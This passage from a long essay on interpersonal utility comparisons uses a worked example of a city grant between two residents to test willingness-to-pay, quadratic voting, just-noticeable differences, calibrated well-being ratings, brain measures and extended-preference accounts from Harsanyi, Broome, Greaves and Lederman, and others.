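The same interval is more than narrow enough to settle other cases. Suppose Dev is in severe pain, and a nurse has time either to fetch his medicine or to fetch Clara a flavour of ice cream that she mildly prefers to the one she has. If the relief is worth 200 units on Dev's scale and the ice cream 0.1 on Clara's, the relief scores 100 at w = 0.5 and 400 at w = 2, while the ice cream scores 0.1 in both cases. The ice cream would score higher only if w were below 1/2,000. Fischer and Sebo describe a similar choice, between a patient with a severed artery and one with a papercut. They recommend asking whether the likely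 errors in a comparison would change the decision, and in such a case those errors would not.

Cases this lopsided need only a rough comparison. If each of a million Romans lost as many units on his own scale as Nero gained on his, Nero's gain would outweigh their losses only if each of his units counted for more than a million times one of theirs. Even someone who thinks Nero might feel everything a thousand times more intensely can therefore answer Sen's question. The same goes for the nurse. Sen's example counts against the view that the weights have no limits, but it leaves those limits extremely wide.

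Something else has to narrow them. Pivato, whose model concerns how well off people are, assumes that for any condition one person could be in, another person would clearly be better off in some condition, possibly an extreme one, and clearly worse off in some other. He thinks it uncontroversial that someone healthy and safe is better off than someone dying of haemorrhagic fever. If Clara's and Dev's cardinal utilities also measure how well off they are, such judgements put limits on w. Suppose everyone agrees that Dev in severe pain, at −200, is worse off than Clara is with drug research, and that Dev after some great stroke of luck, at 200, is better off than Clara is with music. Then Clara's gap of 10 units fits inside a gap of 400 of Dev's, so 10 is less than 400w and w is above 1/40. Tighter limits would require much finer judgements than telling health from fever. To raise the lower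 limit to 0.5, people would have to find two such conditions of Dev's only 20 units apart. To bring the upper limit down to 2, they would need two conditions of his, at least 5 units apart, that both clearly fall between Clara's two.

Pivato argues that crude comparisons are enough for many questions of public policy, such as whether to tax the extremely rich to help the destitute, pay for emergency medicine, or quarantine a few people to stop a deadly plague. Robbins could agree with all these policies and still maintain that the underlying comparisons are value judgements that nearly everybody happens to share. Widespread agreement about Nero doesn't prove Robbins wrong, particularly as people have other reasons to disapprove of Nero. But it makes the dispute less urgent when lives are at stake, and limits it to cases more like the grant.

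Pivato distinguishes two readings of the interval. On the first, w has a true value somewhere in the interval, and the interval's width reflects human ignorance. On the second, w has no true value, and all that is true about Clara and Dev is that weights outside the interval are wrong. The difference might seem important for the city, because if the true weight is merely unknown, the council could take an average, as it could for any other unknown quantity. If it regards every value of w from 0.5 to 2 as equally likely, the average is 1.25, which is above 10/9, and drug research wins by 12.5 to 11.25.

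But the council could just as well have counted in Dev's units and asked how much a unit of Clara's is worth. That also lies between 0.5 and 2. If every value is again equally likely, the average is again 1.25, so music scores 12.5 + 1 = 13.5 and drug research scores 10. Music now wins, although the range and the assumption of equal likelihood are the same. So believing in a hidden fact is not enough for the council to decide. It would also need evidence about which weights are more likely, or a reason to count in one person's units rather than the other's.

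## Can preference strength be measured from choices, reports or brains?

Evidence about the relative weight would have to come from what Clara and Dev do, say or show. In 1957 the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure in order to relate their units of utility. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) opens with that remark. Researchers have proposed candidates, including a dollar, a vote, the smallest difference a person can notice, a point on a rating scale and a change in brain activity. Each needs a bridging assumption, a claim that links measurements of one person to measurements of another. Usually the assumption is that equal amounts of the thing measured stand for equally strong desires.

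### Willingness to pay

In a cost-benefit analysis, economists estimate the most that each person would pay to get what they want. They add up the amounts on each side and recommend the option with the larger total.

To see what this measures, suppose we know that w is exactly 10/9, the tie point, so Clara and Dev each have 10 units at stake on a common scale. Clara earns $200,000 a year and Dev earns $20,000, and an extra dollar matters ten times as much to him as to her.

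| | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of desire on the common scale | 10 | 10 |
| Value of an extra dollar on that scale | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Most that he or she would pay | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment as a share of income | 5% | 5% |

Clara outbids Dev ten to one, although she doesn't want the music any more than he does. If she wanted it only a fifth as much, she would still pay $2,000 and win. Pivato points out more generally that the rich tend to get less utility from each dollar, so a wealthy minority can buy the policy it prefers.

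Giving people a reason to bid honestly doesn't solve this. Economists have designed auctions for public decisions, known as Groves–Clarke mechanisms, in which nobody gains by misstating a bid. In Clarke's version, the option with the highest total wins, and anyone whose bid changes the result pays the amount the others lose by the change. Clara would bid $10,000 and Dev $1,000, so the city would fund music and Clara would pay $1,000. Both bids would truthfully state what the result is worth to each person in money, but they wouldn't show how strongly either person wants it.

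Correcting Dev's bid by multiplying it by ten requires assuming that a dollar matters ten times as much to him. That assumption is itself an interpersonal comparison, which his choices between lotteries can't establish.

Caradonna and Raines work out when something like money can serve as a common unit. They start with a rule for adding any quantity t of some good to an outcome, which could mean adding t dollars or increasing everything in the outcome by a certain proportion. The good is a unit for a person's utility function u if

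u(outcome with t more of the good) = u(outcome) + t

for every outcome and every feasible t. Dollars meet this condition only if an extra dollar adds the same amount of utility however much the person already has. When one good meets the condition for everybody's utility functions, Caradonna and Raines call those functions comparable. They don't claim that equal numbers then reflect equal feelings, only that a planner has a justification for treating the numbers as if they were on one scale.

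More than one unit may be available, and the choice between them can change which option wins, as it can with the bids in the grant case. If Dev were willing to pay $1,200, he would offer 6% of his income against Clara's 5%. He would win if the council measured bids as shares of income and lose if it measured them in dollars. Caradonna and Raines accept that further economic or moral considerations must settle which unit to use.

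They also find a problem with money-metric utility, a standard measure of how well off a person is, based on the money he or she would need, at fixed prices, to be that well off. In one of their examples, a planner compares two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Adding up money metrics favours one reform, while adding up utilities measured in a common unit favours the other.

### A fixed budget of votes

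The city could remove the effect of wealth by giving everyone the same number of voting credits to spread over several decisions. In quadratic voting, n votes on one issue cost n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each further vote on an issue costs more than the last, so people have a reason to save some credits for other things they care about. (If people can buy credits with money, the advantage of the rich returns.)

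Suppose everyone has 100 credits for two ballots, one on the grant and one on a new tram line. Dev has 9 units at stake in the grant and 12 in the tram. Assume he thinks that each vote, on either ballot, is equally likely to help. If he has cast x votes on the grant and y on the tram, one more vote costs about 2x credits on the first ballot and 2y on the second. He does best when his last credit brings the same benefit on both:

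9/2x = 12/2y, so x/y = 9/12.

He also uses all 100 of his credits, so x² + y² = 100. He therefore casts 6 votes on the grant and 8 on the tram, using 36 and 64 credits. Clara doesn't care about the tram and casts all 10 of her votes on the grant, so music wins by 10 votes to 6.

If Dev lost interest in the tram, he would cast 10 votes for drug research and the ballot would tie, although he would want the research no more than before. If all his desires became ten times stronger, he would still cast 6 votes and 8. His votes show how much he wants the research relative to the other things on the ballot. The same is true in schemes where every vote costs one credit, because multiplying all of a person's stakes by ten doesn't change the trade-offs between them.

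The council can read the votes as a comparison between people only if it assumes that everyone has the same total amount at stake across the ballots. This is false for someone who barely cares about any of them. If Clara had only a slight preference for music and no view on trams, she would still cast 10 votes. The result also depends on who sets the agenda, since adding an issue that matters to Dev reduces his influence over the grant. Some people will still think that equal budgets share out influence fairly, which is a reason to use the scheme even if it doesn't measure desire.

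A simpler method is to ask people only to rank the gaps between pairs of options by size. With four options there are six pairs. The gap between music and drug research is the largest of Clara's six but only the second largest of Dev's, because the gap between drug research and no grant is even larger for him. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) uses such rankings to compare people, and shows that the results can differ from comparisons of utility differences. For example, Clara's gap ranks higher whatever w is, but Dev has more at stake if w is 2.

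### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as a unit. This unit doesn't depend on a person's wealth or on what else is on the ballot. He wrote that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Argenziano and Gilboa quote the sentence in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018) and defend the idea with a theorem.

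The just-noticeable difference is a unit from research on perception. Someone who lifts two similar weights can't always tell which is heavier, and the just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference they can detect with some fixed probability, usually 75%. Luce applied this to preferences in 1956, using the example of coffee. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar, so a drinker is indifferent between a cup with no sugar and a cup with one grain, between one grain and two, and so on. But most drinkers are not indifferent between no sugar and a thousand grains.

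In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than a threshold δ. Once δ is fixed, the scale can hardly be stretched, because any two utility functions that fit the person's choices must agree on how many steps of size δ lie between two options. Dividing each person's utilities by their own δ measures everyone's utility in steps. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that choices alone can therefore support a statement such as "Dev gains more steps than Clara loses".

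A separate question is whether one of Clara's steps should count as much as one of Dev's. Argenziano and Gilboa answer it with an axiom they call Consistency: society should prefer a change that affects only one person's consumption if and only if that person prefers it. The "if" part is hard to object to. The "only if" part implies that when the person can't tell the difference, society should also be indifferent.

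The "only if" part is what makes the steps equal. Society has a threshold of its own, δ₀. If Clara gains slightly less than one step, she notices nothing and society must be indifferent. If she gains slightly more than one step, both she and society must prefer the change. One step for Clara is therefore worth exactly δ₀ to society, and by the same reasoning so is one step for Dev. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that, among allocations that differ by whole steps, society's utility must be

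U = c + δ₀(u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ),

where c is a constant. They summarise the rule as "one person, one jnd". If we kept only the "if" part of the axiom, society could count some people's steps for more than others'.

In several everyday cases the rule agrees with what most people think. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while a healthy driver may not. A starving person would clearly notice the loaf of bread a dollar buys, but someone who already consumes $500 worth of goods a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar's worth. So the rule gives the parking space to the disabled driver and supports taxing the rich more heavily than the poor, without anyone having to assume at the start that disabled or poor people have greater needs.

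Suppose that 20 noticeable steps lie between drug research and music for Clara, and 30 for Dev. If drug research is chosen over music, Clara loses 20 steps and Dev gains 30, so counting each step equally favors drug research. If steps are the same size all along each person's lottery scale, one step is 10/20 = 0.5 units for Clara and 9/30 = 0.3 units for Dev. Counting each step equally then requires 0.3w = 0.5, so w is 5/3, or about 1.67, which is above the tie point of 10/9.

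The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who had derived a similar result from a different axiom in 1975, points out that Consistency is convincing only if people care only about their own private consumption and public goods stay fixed. The city's grant pays for public projects, and Clara objects to research she would never take part in. Ng suggests holding other people's utility fixed instead of their consumption. He argues that the same proof then works, but that data on consumer choices are no longer enough. To apply his version, the council would have to find changes that make Clara better off without changing how well off Dev is.

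Even where the theorem applies, someone who notices finer differences does not necessarily care more about them. Argenziano and Gilboa raise this objection themselves, using the example of dividing two bottles of wine of different quality between a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur notices many steps between the bottles and the layperson notices few, so the rule gives the better wine to the connoisseur. They reply that taste can develop, and add a second period to the model in which people who drank good wine earlier notice more steps. Counting steps over both periods can then favour giving the layperson some of the good wine at the start.

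This helps people who could learn to notice more, but not someone who will never notice fine differences and cares a great deal about coarse ones. Clara might have a trained ear and distinguish dozens of grades of orchestral playing without minding much which she hears. Dev might see only two possibilities, that the trial happens or doesn't, and care about that more than anything else in his life. The rule would count his desire as a single step.

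It also fails to detect the kind of difference Jevons described. If all of Dev's desires and the smallest difference he can notice both became a thousand times larger, 30 steps would still separate his two outcomes. And the 75% threshold is a convention. At 90%, every step would be larger and both counts would fall, but not necessarily in proportion. If Clara's fell to 15 and Dev's to 14, music would win. Developers of language models face a related question when they use how consistently people choose one answer over another to infer how much better it is.

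Edgeworth did not think his unit would lead to equal treatment. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) quotes his remark that equality "is not involved in the very meaning of utility". He thought beings differ in their capacity for pleasure, and the paper links this to a belief in an evolutionary hierarchy that made social inequality look natural. A council that counted noticeable steps would need a way to test claims of finer sensibility, since people who think theirs is finer have an interest in saying so.

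### Ratings

The council could also ask people how they would feel. Surveys of happiness and life satisfaction record a number from each respondent, and most researchers assume that everyone uses the scale the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption and developed a correction in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*.

They added calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. In nine of them, respondents rated things like how dark a circle was or how curvy a line was. The other nine described a situation, such as being more or less able to remember things, which respondents rated as if it were their own. If two people give the same circle different numbers, they are probably using the scale differently.

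Benjamin and colleagues surveyed American workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk between June and December 2022. Of the 5,970 people who finished the survey, 3,358 made up the main sample after quality checks. They answered the 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about their well-being, all on a slider from 0 to 100. People who gave higher numbers on the visual questions also tended to rate their own well-being higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but how dark someone thinks a circle is should have nothing to do with how well their life is going. For the described situations the correlation was 0.39, although part of that may be because respondents filled in missing details from their own lives.

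One person's answers to the calibration questions were roughly a straight-line function of another's. Correcting for how someone uses the scale therefore takes two numbers, a "shifter" for how high their answers are overall and a "stretcher" for how widely they spread.

| | Average respondent | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light circle | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Medium circle | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dark circle | 70 | 90 | 60 |

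Clara's answers spread twice as widely as the average respondent's, and Dev's spread half as widely. Suppose Clara expects her satisfaction to be 85 if the city funds music and 25 if it funds drug research, while Dev expects 45 with music and 65 with drug research. Her gap of 60 is three times his gap of 20. Dividing each gap by that person's spread relative to the average gives 60/2 = 30 for Clara and 20/0.5 = 40 for Dev, so after the correction Dev has more at stake.

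In the actual data, correcting for scale use and random error removed more than half of the variation in well-being between people. The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction was related to characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher between people persisted over a median gap of seven weeks. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues had people report their height both in ordinary units and on a 0–100 scale, and the correction brought the two into closer agreement.

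A referee for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, called the method a major innovation but asked for more diverse and reliable samples. The method also works better for groups than for individuals, and the council wants to compare two individuals, Clara and Dev. With only a few calibration questions, one person's corrected score is biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues estimate averages and other statistics for whole populations.

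The bridging assumption here is that people use the scale for their feelings as they use it, on average, for the calibration questions. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question, and the rest is specific to particular topics. A more basic difficulty is that a researcher can show Clara and Dev the same circle but can't give them the same feeling to rate. If Dev felt everything ten times as intensely and took "highest level possible" to mean his own highest level, his answers about circles would not reveal it.

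*Shifts in subjective well being scales* describes how this could happen within one life. Someone who rates her life 8 out of 10 has an experience that changes her idea of how good life can get. She now thinks of herself as 8 out of 50, which is equivalent to 1.6 out of 10, although her life is no worse. The mind-altering drugs that Dev wants researchers to study might have this effect, and it is hard to see why the change would show up in how the people who take them rate a circle.

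Differences in how people space their answers on a rating scale also distort comparisons. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers, allowing for the possibility that equal steps on the scale don't stand for equal steps in well-being. This rarely changed whether something raised or lowered well-being. But even mild unevenness made estimates of the relative size of effects unreliable, and the grant decision depends on relative size. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some respondents use only a few focal values of the scale, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. Because Clara is richer than Dev, these errors won't cancel out when we compare their answers.

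### Brain activity

Some writers hope that neuroscience can avoid the problems with measuring preferences through money or words. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine claims that the brain values food, drink, money and music in a "common currency", and that this answers the traditional objections to utilitarianism. But that currency may be common only within each person's brain. Pine, Seymour and colleagues (2009), in *Encoding of marginal utility across time in the human brain*, found that activity in the dorsal striatum, part of a deep brain region involved in reward, tracked the marginal utility of rewards. This helps explain how a person weighs one reward against another, but not how one person's signal relates to another's.

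Researchers also often use self-reports to identify the brain signal. Kawabata and Zeki (2008), in *The Neural Correlates of Desire*, scanned 18 people who looked at pictures of events, objects and people and classified each as desirable, indifferent or undesirable. In part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, activity rose linearly with how desirable they said the pictures were. A council that used this signal to check what Clara and Dev say would be relying on a link that the experimenters established from self-reports.

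Experiments that compare people have mostly looked at money, because nearly everyone expects a given sum to matter more to the poor. In a 2007 experiment, the neuroscientist Philippe Tobler and his colleagues showed people cards with different shapes, one of which was always followed by a picture of a 20-pence coin. Participants could take a coin home if they correctly predicted when it would appear. According to Marginal Revolution's *Can Marginal Utility be Measured?* (2007), poorer people learned the pattern in about 12 trials and richer people in about 35. Scientific American's *Money Talks* reports that when the team repeated the task in a brain scanner, activity in the midbrain and striatum increased more in poorer people.

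This shows that the coin was worth more to the poorer participants only if we assume, as List identified, that equal readings go with equal utilities. Perhaps the poorer participants paid closer attention, or learned faster for some other reason. The measure gave the answer most people expected, which counts in its favour. But researchers who trust the signal because it agrees with a comparison they already accept can't use it as independent proof of that comparison.

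The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) is funding a more ambitious attempt. JST's *Maximizing well-being and agency* describes a project, led by Kenji Matsumoto of Tamagawa University, to develop indicators of happiness that are comparable between people. His colleague Kaosu Matsumori works on the comparison part. JST cites earlier work by Matsumori and others that identified a brain region where activity correlates with errors in predicting utility, meaning how far a reward exceeds or falls short of what the person expected. According to JST's *Progress Report* on the work up to fiscal 2023, the team analysed scans from the ABCD study, a large American study of adolescent development, and found that the marginal utility of money falls as income rises across individuals. The report gives neither the number of participants nor the task they performed, so it is hard to say how strong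 the evidence is. The finding also depends on the same assumption as Tobler's.

Researchers could try to calibrate each person's brain signal against an experience that both people have. Suppose that learning of a win rather than a loss raises the signal by 0.6% in Clara and 0.4% in Dev. These figures partly reflect blood flow, which varies between people for reasons unrelated to desire. So the researchers also give each of them a sip of the same juice, which raises Clara's signal by 0.3% and Dev's by 0.1%. By this measure, winning is worth two sips to Clara and four to Dev. Dev therefore has the stronger preference for winning, but only if a sip of juice is worth the same to both of them.

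Other researchers have scanned the person who makes the comparison. *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization* (2024) reports that people can learn others' preferences by watching them choose, and can then make decisions as if maximising those people's total utility. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region linked to reward, represented both the strength of other people's preferences and their combined welfare. This is good evidence that observers put other people's preferences on a common scale, but it doesn't show that any observer's scale is correct or that two observers would use the same one.

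Zhu (2025), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that brain data can inform judgements about welfare only when combined with an explicit model of how the brain computes value and a defended standard of what makes a person better off. The philosophical article *(F)utility Exposed* (2022) argues that attempts to measure utility in the brain face severe problems, and that solving them would still not make the measures a foundation for decision theory.

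### What an AI could do with all of these data

An AI that had every bid, vote, choice, rating and scan could predict what Clara and Dev would do far better than a council could. It could learn how much more Dev would bid if he were richer and how he would vote if the tram were not on the ballot. It could allow for Clara's habit of giving extreme ratings. It could also test its predictions against the choices Dev makes.

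Its designers would still have to supply the bridging assumption. Suppose two programs correctly predict everything Clara and Dev will do. The designers of one assume that a noticeable step is worth the same to everyone, so its weight is 5/3, as calculated above, and it recommends drug research. The designers of the other assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Clara would pay $10,000 for 10 of her units, or $1,000 each, and Dev would pay $1,000 for 9 of his, or about $111 each. That program's weight is therefore about 0.11, and it recommends music. Observing Clara and Dev can't show which weight is right, because both programs make the same predictions.

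The council could reject the second assumption because it implies that a dollar is worth no more to a poor man than to a rich woman. That is a good reason, but it comes from a general judgement about rich and poor people that the program didn't learn from Clara's or Dev's data. Combining several measures would also help if they agreed, because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. Wealth distorts bids, for example, but has no obvious effect on how many differences a person can notice. If every measure with a plausible bridging assumption favoured the same option, the council would have a reasonable case for choosing it. Agreement could still mislead if the measures shared a flaw, as they would if researchers had calibrated them all against self-reports.

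Programs that learn from many people at once often estimate what they don't know about one person from others with similar records. If Clara and Dev gave similar ratings and had similar scans, the program might estimate that they felt equally strongly, and report a weight to three decimal places. That precise figure would depend on the assumption that similar records indicate similar feelings, which may be easy to overlook. The human researchers had to make the same assumption.

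## Can we compare by imagining ourselves in another person's place?

Every measure so far starts from two separate scales and needs an assumption to connect them. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi each proposed starting with a single scale, in the mind of one observer. She imagines being Clara, with Clara's tastes, in a city that funds music. She then imagines being Dev, with Dev's tastes, in a city that funds drug research, and asks herself which she would rather be. Philosophers call her answer an extended preference. Unlike an ordinary preference, which compares outcomes for one person, it can compare being one person in one situation with being a different person in a different situation.

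The words "with Clara's tastes" matter because an observer who finds orchestras dull learns little about Clara by picturing herself in the concert hall with her own tastes. She has to imagine loving the music as Clara does. Arrow, who called this exercise extended sympathy, suggested counting a person's tastes among the person's goods. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome, 1993) quotes a passage in which Arrow's list of goods includes both wine and "the ability to enjoy and discriminate".

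The observer compares levels of well-being when she ranks such positions. If she would rather be Clara with music than Dev with his research, she considers Clara better off. Harsanyi's observer also ranks lotteries over positions so that she can compare differences in well-being.

### From imagined lives to a relative weight

Suppose the observer is Ingrid, who admires discipline and tradition. With two people and four options, she has eight positions to rank. She would most like to be Clara with music and least like to be Dev with no grant, so we can score those positions 100 and 0. She finds being Clara with drug research exactly as good as a 20% chance of the best position and an 80% chance of the worst, so it scores 20. By the same method, being Dev with drug research scores 60.

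These four numbers are enough if Ingrid also follows what Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, which requires her to use Clara's own preferences when she compares Clara's positions, and Dev's when she compares his. Between drug research and music, Clara's utility rises by 10 units, which is 80 points on Ingrid's scale, so each of Clara's units is worth 8 points. Dev's 10 units cover 60 points, so each is worth 6. The relative weight w is therefore 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the tie point of 10/9, so music wins. The observer's extended preferences thus determine the weights, which Harsanyi's aggregation theorem left unspecified.

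To keep the observer impartial, Harsanyi asked her to choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. If the city funds music, Ingrid has an even chance of being Clara, with a utility of 100, or Dev, with a utility of 6, so the average is 53. If it funds drug research, the utilities are 20 and 60, so the average is 40. With equal chances, an observer who satisfies expected utility theory always picks the policy with the highest average utility, which is how Harsanyi arrived at a form of utilitarianism. Because the chances are equal, Ingrid can't favour whoever she expects to be, but she can still value one kind of life as highly as she likes.

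### Can anyone prefer to be someone else?

The observer's question may seem to make no sense, because Clara could not have been Dev and so there is apparently no situation for her to want. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) considers several replies. The legal scholar Matthew Adler treats an extended preference between two people's positions as a belief about which of them is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this gives up the original aim of basing comparisons on preferences. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve suggests imagining that Clara has severe amnesia and asking whether she would rather learn that she is Clara with music or Dev with his research.

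Greaves and Lederman think that Clara doesn't need amnesia. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who notices in a supermarket that someone is spilling sugar. He straightens the sack in his own cart only when he realises that he is the one making the mess. He could believe that John Perry is making the mess without knowing that he is John Perry, so his realisation is a different belief. If people can have beliefs of this kind about themselves, they can have preferences of the same kind. They can also prefer things that they know to be false, as a patient can prefer to be cured while knowing that she will stay ill. So Clara can have a preference about being Dev even though she knows who she is.

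This seems a good answer to the charge of nonsense. But two observers might still have different extended preferences, and then the weight would depend on which observer the council asks.

### Two observers who know the same facts

Omar admires exploration. He knows as much about both lives as Ingrid does, and he also accepts Clara's preferences about her own life and Dev's about his. The table compares the two observers' answers.

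| | Ingrid | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Being Clara with music | 100 | 60 |
| Being Clara with drug research | 20 | 0 |
| Being Dev with drug research | 60 | 100 |
| Being Dev with no grant | 0 | 10 |
| Value of one of Clara's units | 8 | 6 |
| Value of one of Dev's units | 6 | 9 |
| Relative weight (w) | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Omar's weight is above 10/9, so he would fund drug research. His weight differs from Ingrid's because each observer thinks more is at stake in the kind of life he or she admires. Ingrid thinks it matters enormously whether someone devoted to a musical tradition sees it flourish, and Omar thinks the same about someone devoted to exploring the mind. Preferring one life to the other wouldn't by itself change the weights. If Ingrid lowered both of Clara's positions by 15 points, one of Clara's units would still be worth 8 points and w would still be 0.75.

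Two observers might disagree about whether a life of adventure with a taste for adventure is better than a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi believed that such disagreements arise because the lives are described in too little detail. As Greaves and Lederman explain his argument, psychological laws determine what anyone prefers, given that person's genes and history. If the observers added to each life the causes that produced the taste, he argued, they would rank the lives alike. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm similarly proposed that whatever makes two people's preferences differ should be put "within the object of the preferences".

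Suppose Ingrid and Omar try this. They learn that Clara had a strict and brilliant piano teacher and that Dev spent his childhood moving from country to country, and they add these facts to the two lives. Ingrid now understands why Dev values exploration, and she may also understand why she herself values tradition. But her own upbringing still shapes how she ranks the lives, including the parts about teachers and travel. She can still prefer Clara's life, and Omar can still prefer Dev's.

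Broome explains what has gone wrong by distinguishing the causes of a preference from its objects. He imagines someone who cares more about comfort and less about excitement with age. If c is the amount of comfort, e the amount of excitement and t the person's age, the following function represents those preferences:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from about 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60, using natural logarithms. It may look as if the person likes getting older. But dividing U by t/100 gives

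V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age. For the same amounts, V falls from about 9.63 to 6.55. Neither change tells us whether the person likes getting older, because age is a cause of these preferences and the functions don't represent any preference about it.

The same goes for a complete science of preferences. Psychologists might discover one function that takes anyone's history and returns that person's ranking of lives, but it would return different rankings for Ingrid's history and Omar's. Broome calls it "a fantasy" to suppose that people escape the influence of their own history by thinking about it.

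He also discusses another argument for agreement, which he finds in both Harsanyi and Arrow. If Ingrid took on everything about Dev, nothing of Ingrid would be left. Being Dev would then be exactly as good for her as it is for Dev, and the same is true for Omar. So if people prefer whatever would be better for them, Ingrid and Omar must rank the positions the same way.

Broome accepts this argument up to its assumption about what people prefer. Clara can hardly be better off than Dev just because Ingrid would rather be Clara. Ingrid's preference is at most a sign of who is better off, and it may be wrong if she is irrational or badly informed. So the argument shows at most that rational, well-informed observers would agree, and Broome doubts even that. He would rather be an academic than a financial adviser because he values adding to knowledge, and he expects that a financial adviser who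 values an opulent life would prefer her own. He doesn't think either need be mistaken. In his view, some lives are objectively better than others, but some pairs of lives have no objective ranking.

In *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome takes the failure of these arguments as a reason to reject ordinalism, here meaning the view that information about people's well-being can come only from their preferences. He doesn't conclude that comparisons are impossible.

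### Overruling people about their own lives

Ingrid and Omar at least accept what Clara and Dev want for themselves. Greaves and Lederman doubt that a rational observer must do this. In their example, Olga, who prefers academic life, has so little regard for a banker's preferences that she would prefer them to be frustrated if she ever came to have them. Omar might feel the same about Clara's attachment to tradition.

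If observers may overrule people in this way, comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose Clara and Dev are the only observers, and each thinks the other would be better off without the music.

| Place | Clara's ranking | Dev's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Being Dev with no grant | Being Clara with no grant |
| Second | Being Clara with music | Being Dev with music |
| Third | Being Clara with no grant | Being Dev with no grant |
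| Worst | Being Dev with music | Being Clara with music |

Each ranking is consistent. Clara and Dev each want music for themselves, so a theory that respects people's preferences about their own lives must say that each is better off with it. They also agree about two comparisons between people, and it would be strange to overrule them both. But together these four judgments form a cycle, in which Clara with music is better off than Clara with no grant, who is better off than Dev with music, who is better off than Dev with no grant, who is better off than Clara with music.

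To break the circle, a defender of extended preferences could require every rational observer to accept each person's preferences about his or her own life, but it is hard to say what would be irrational about refusing. Greaves and Lederman consider the idea that a fully informed observer would know who is better off, and that a rational one would never prefer contrary to that knowledge. Ingrid and Omar might both still count as rational and informed. In that case, neither Clara with music nor Dev with his research can be better off than the other, because otherwise one of the observers would be preferring contrary to the facts. In a whole country, some pair of observers would disagree in this way about almost any two people's positions. If even one rational person thought education made a life worse, it would be false that an educated person was better off than an uneducated one whose life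 was otherwise the same.

The defender could insist instead that rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly, so that all rational observers would agree. But this is circular, because those facts were supposed to come from rational preferences, and now preferences count as rational because they match the facts. Greaves and Lederman compare this to claiming that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, when being rational includes having true beliefs about mathematics. The defender's remaining option is to let observers overrule people after all. Being Clara with music might then be worse than being Clara without it, even though Clara wants music, and the defender would have abandoned the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

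These objections apply to people who hold that view, but Greaves and Lederman note that Harsanyi sometimes wrote as if he cared about felt satisfaction instead. In that case, Ingrid should put aside her admiration for tradition and estimate how satisfied Clara and Dev would feel. If she and Omar disagreed, at least one of them would be wrong. But this assumes there is a fact about how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, which the sceptics deny.

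### Recent versions of the idea

Some philosophers have tried to make comparisons without asking an observer to change places with anyone. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014), Adler proposed an account based on sympathy. Gandjour explains in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (2024) that Adler was worried about attributes an observer couldn't acquire without becoming someone else. For example, a person born in 1980 can't take on the birth date of someone who lived in the sixteenth century. Adler's observer therefore ranks outcomes out of unreserved sympathy for the other person, and can consider that person's preferences without treating them as decisive.

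In a 2011 paper that Gandjour also examines, Rossi modified Davidson's argument that interpreting people already involves comparing their desires with one's own. Rossi argued that interpreters rely on the belief that people would form the same preferences in the same circumstances. If that belief is justified, an interpreter can work out how strongly Dev wants something by considering how strongly she would want it in his circumstances.

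According to Gandjour, both accounts, like Harsanyi's, fail to provide a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Gandjour thinks Rossi's account allows only comparisons of ratios when people are in different circumstances, as Clara and Dev are. It might establish that Clara wants music five times as much as she wants a new bicycle, and that Dev wants his research ten times as much as he wants a new bicycle. These ratios don't show who has more at stake, just as calibrating brain scans with sips of juice doesn't.

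Gandjour's main objection to Adler is a dilemma. If the sympathetic observer always defers to Clara about her own life, she reaches the same results as an observer who uses empathy. If she may overrule Clara, Adler needs a theory of when she may, and Gandjour doesn't find one. He adds that sympathy depends on background information. A physical limitation may seem less worrying in someone from an earlier century than in someone living today, when better treatment is available. An observer who ignored a person's date of birth could misjudge how much they were suffering.

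Gandjour also objects that Harsanyi's conversion ratios, such as Ingrid's 8 to 6, don't follow from Clara's and Dev's own utility functions. But Harsanyi's method can get the ratios from the observer instead. The more serious problem is that different observers supply different ratios.

### Moral judgements and shared habits

One response to this disagreement is to treat the comparisons as ethical preferences rather than reports of fact. The economist Peter Hammond argued for this in a 1991 essay. On his view, someone who says that one of Dev's units counts for more than one of Clara's is expressing a preference about how an impartial person should trade one against the other. Ingrid's weight of 0.75 and Omar's of 1.5 are then openly moral positions.

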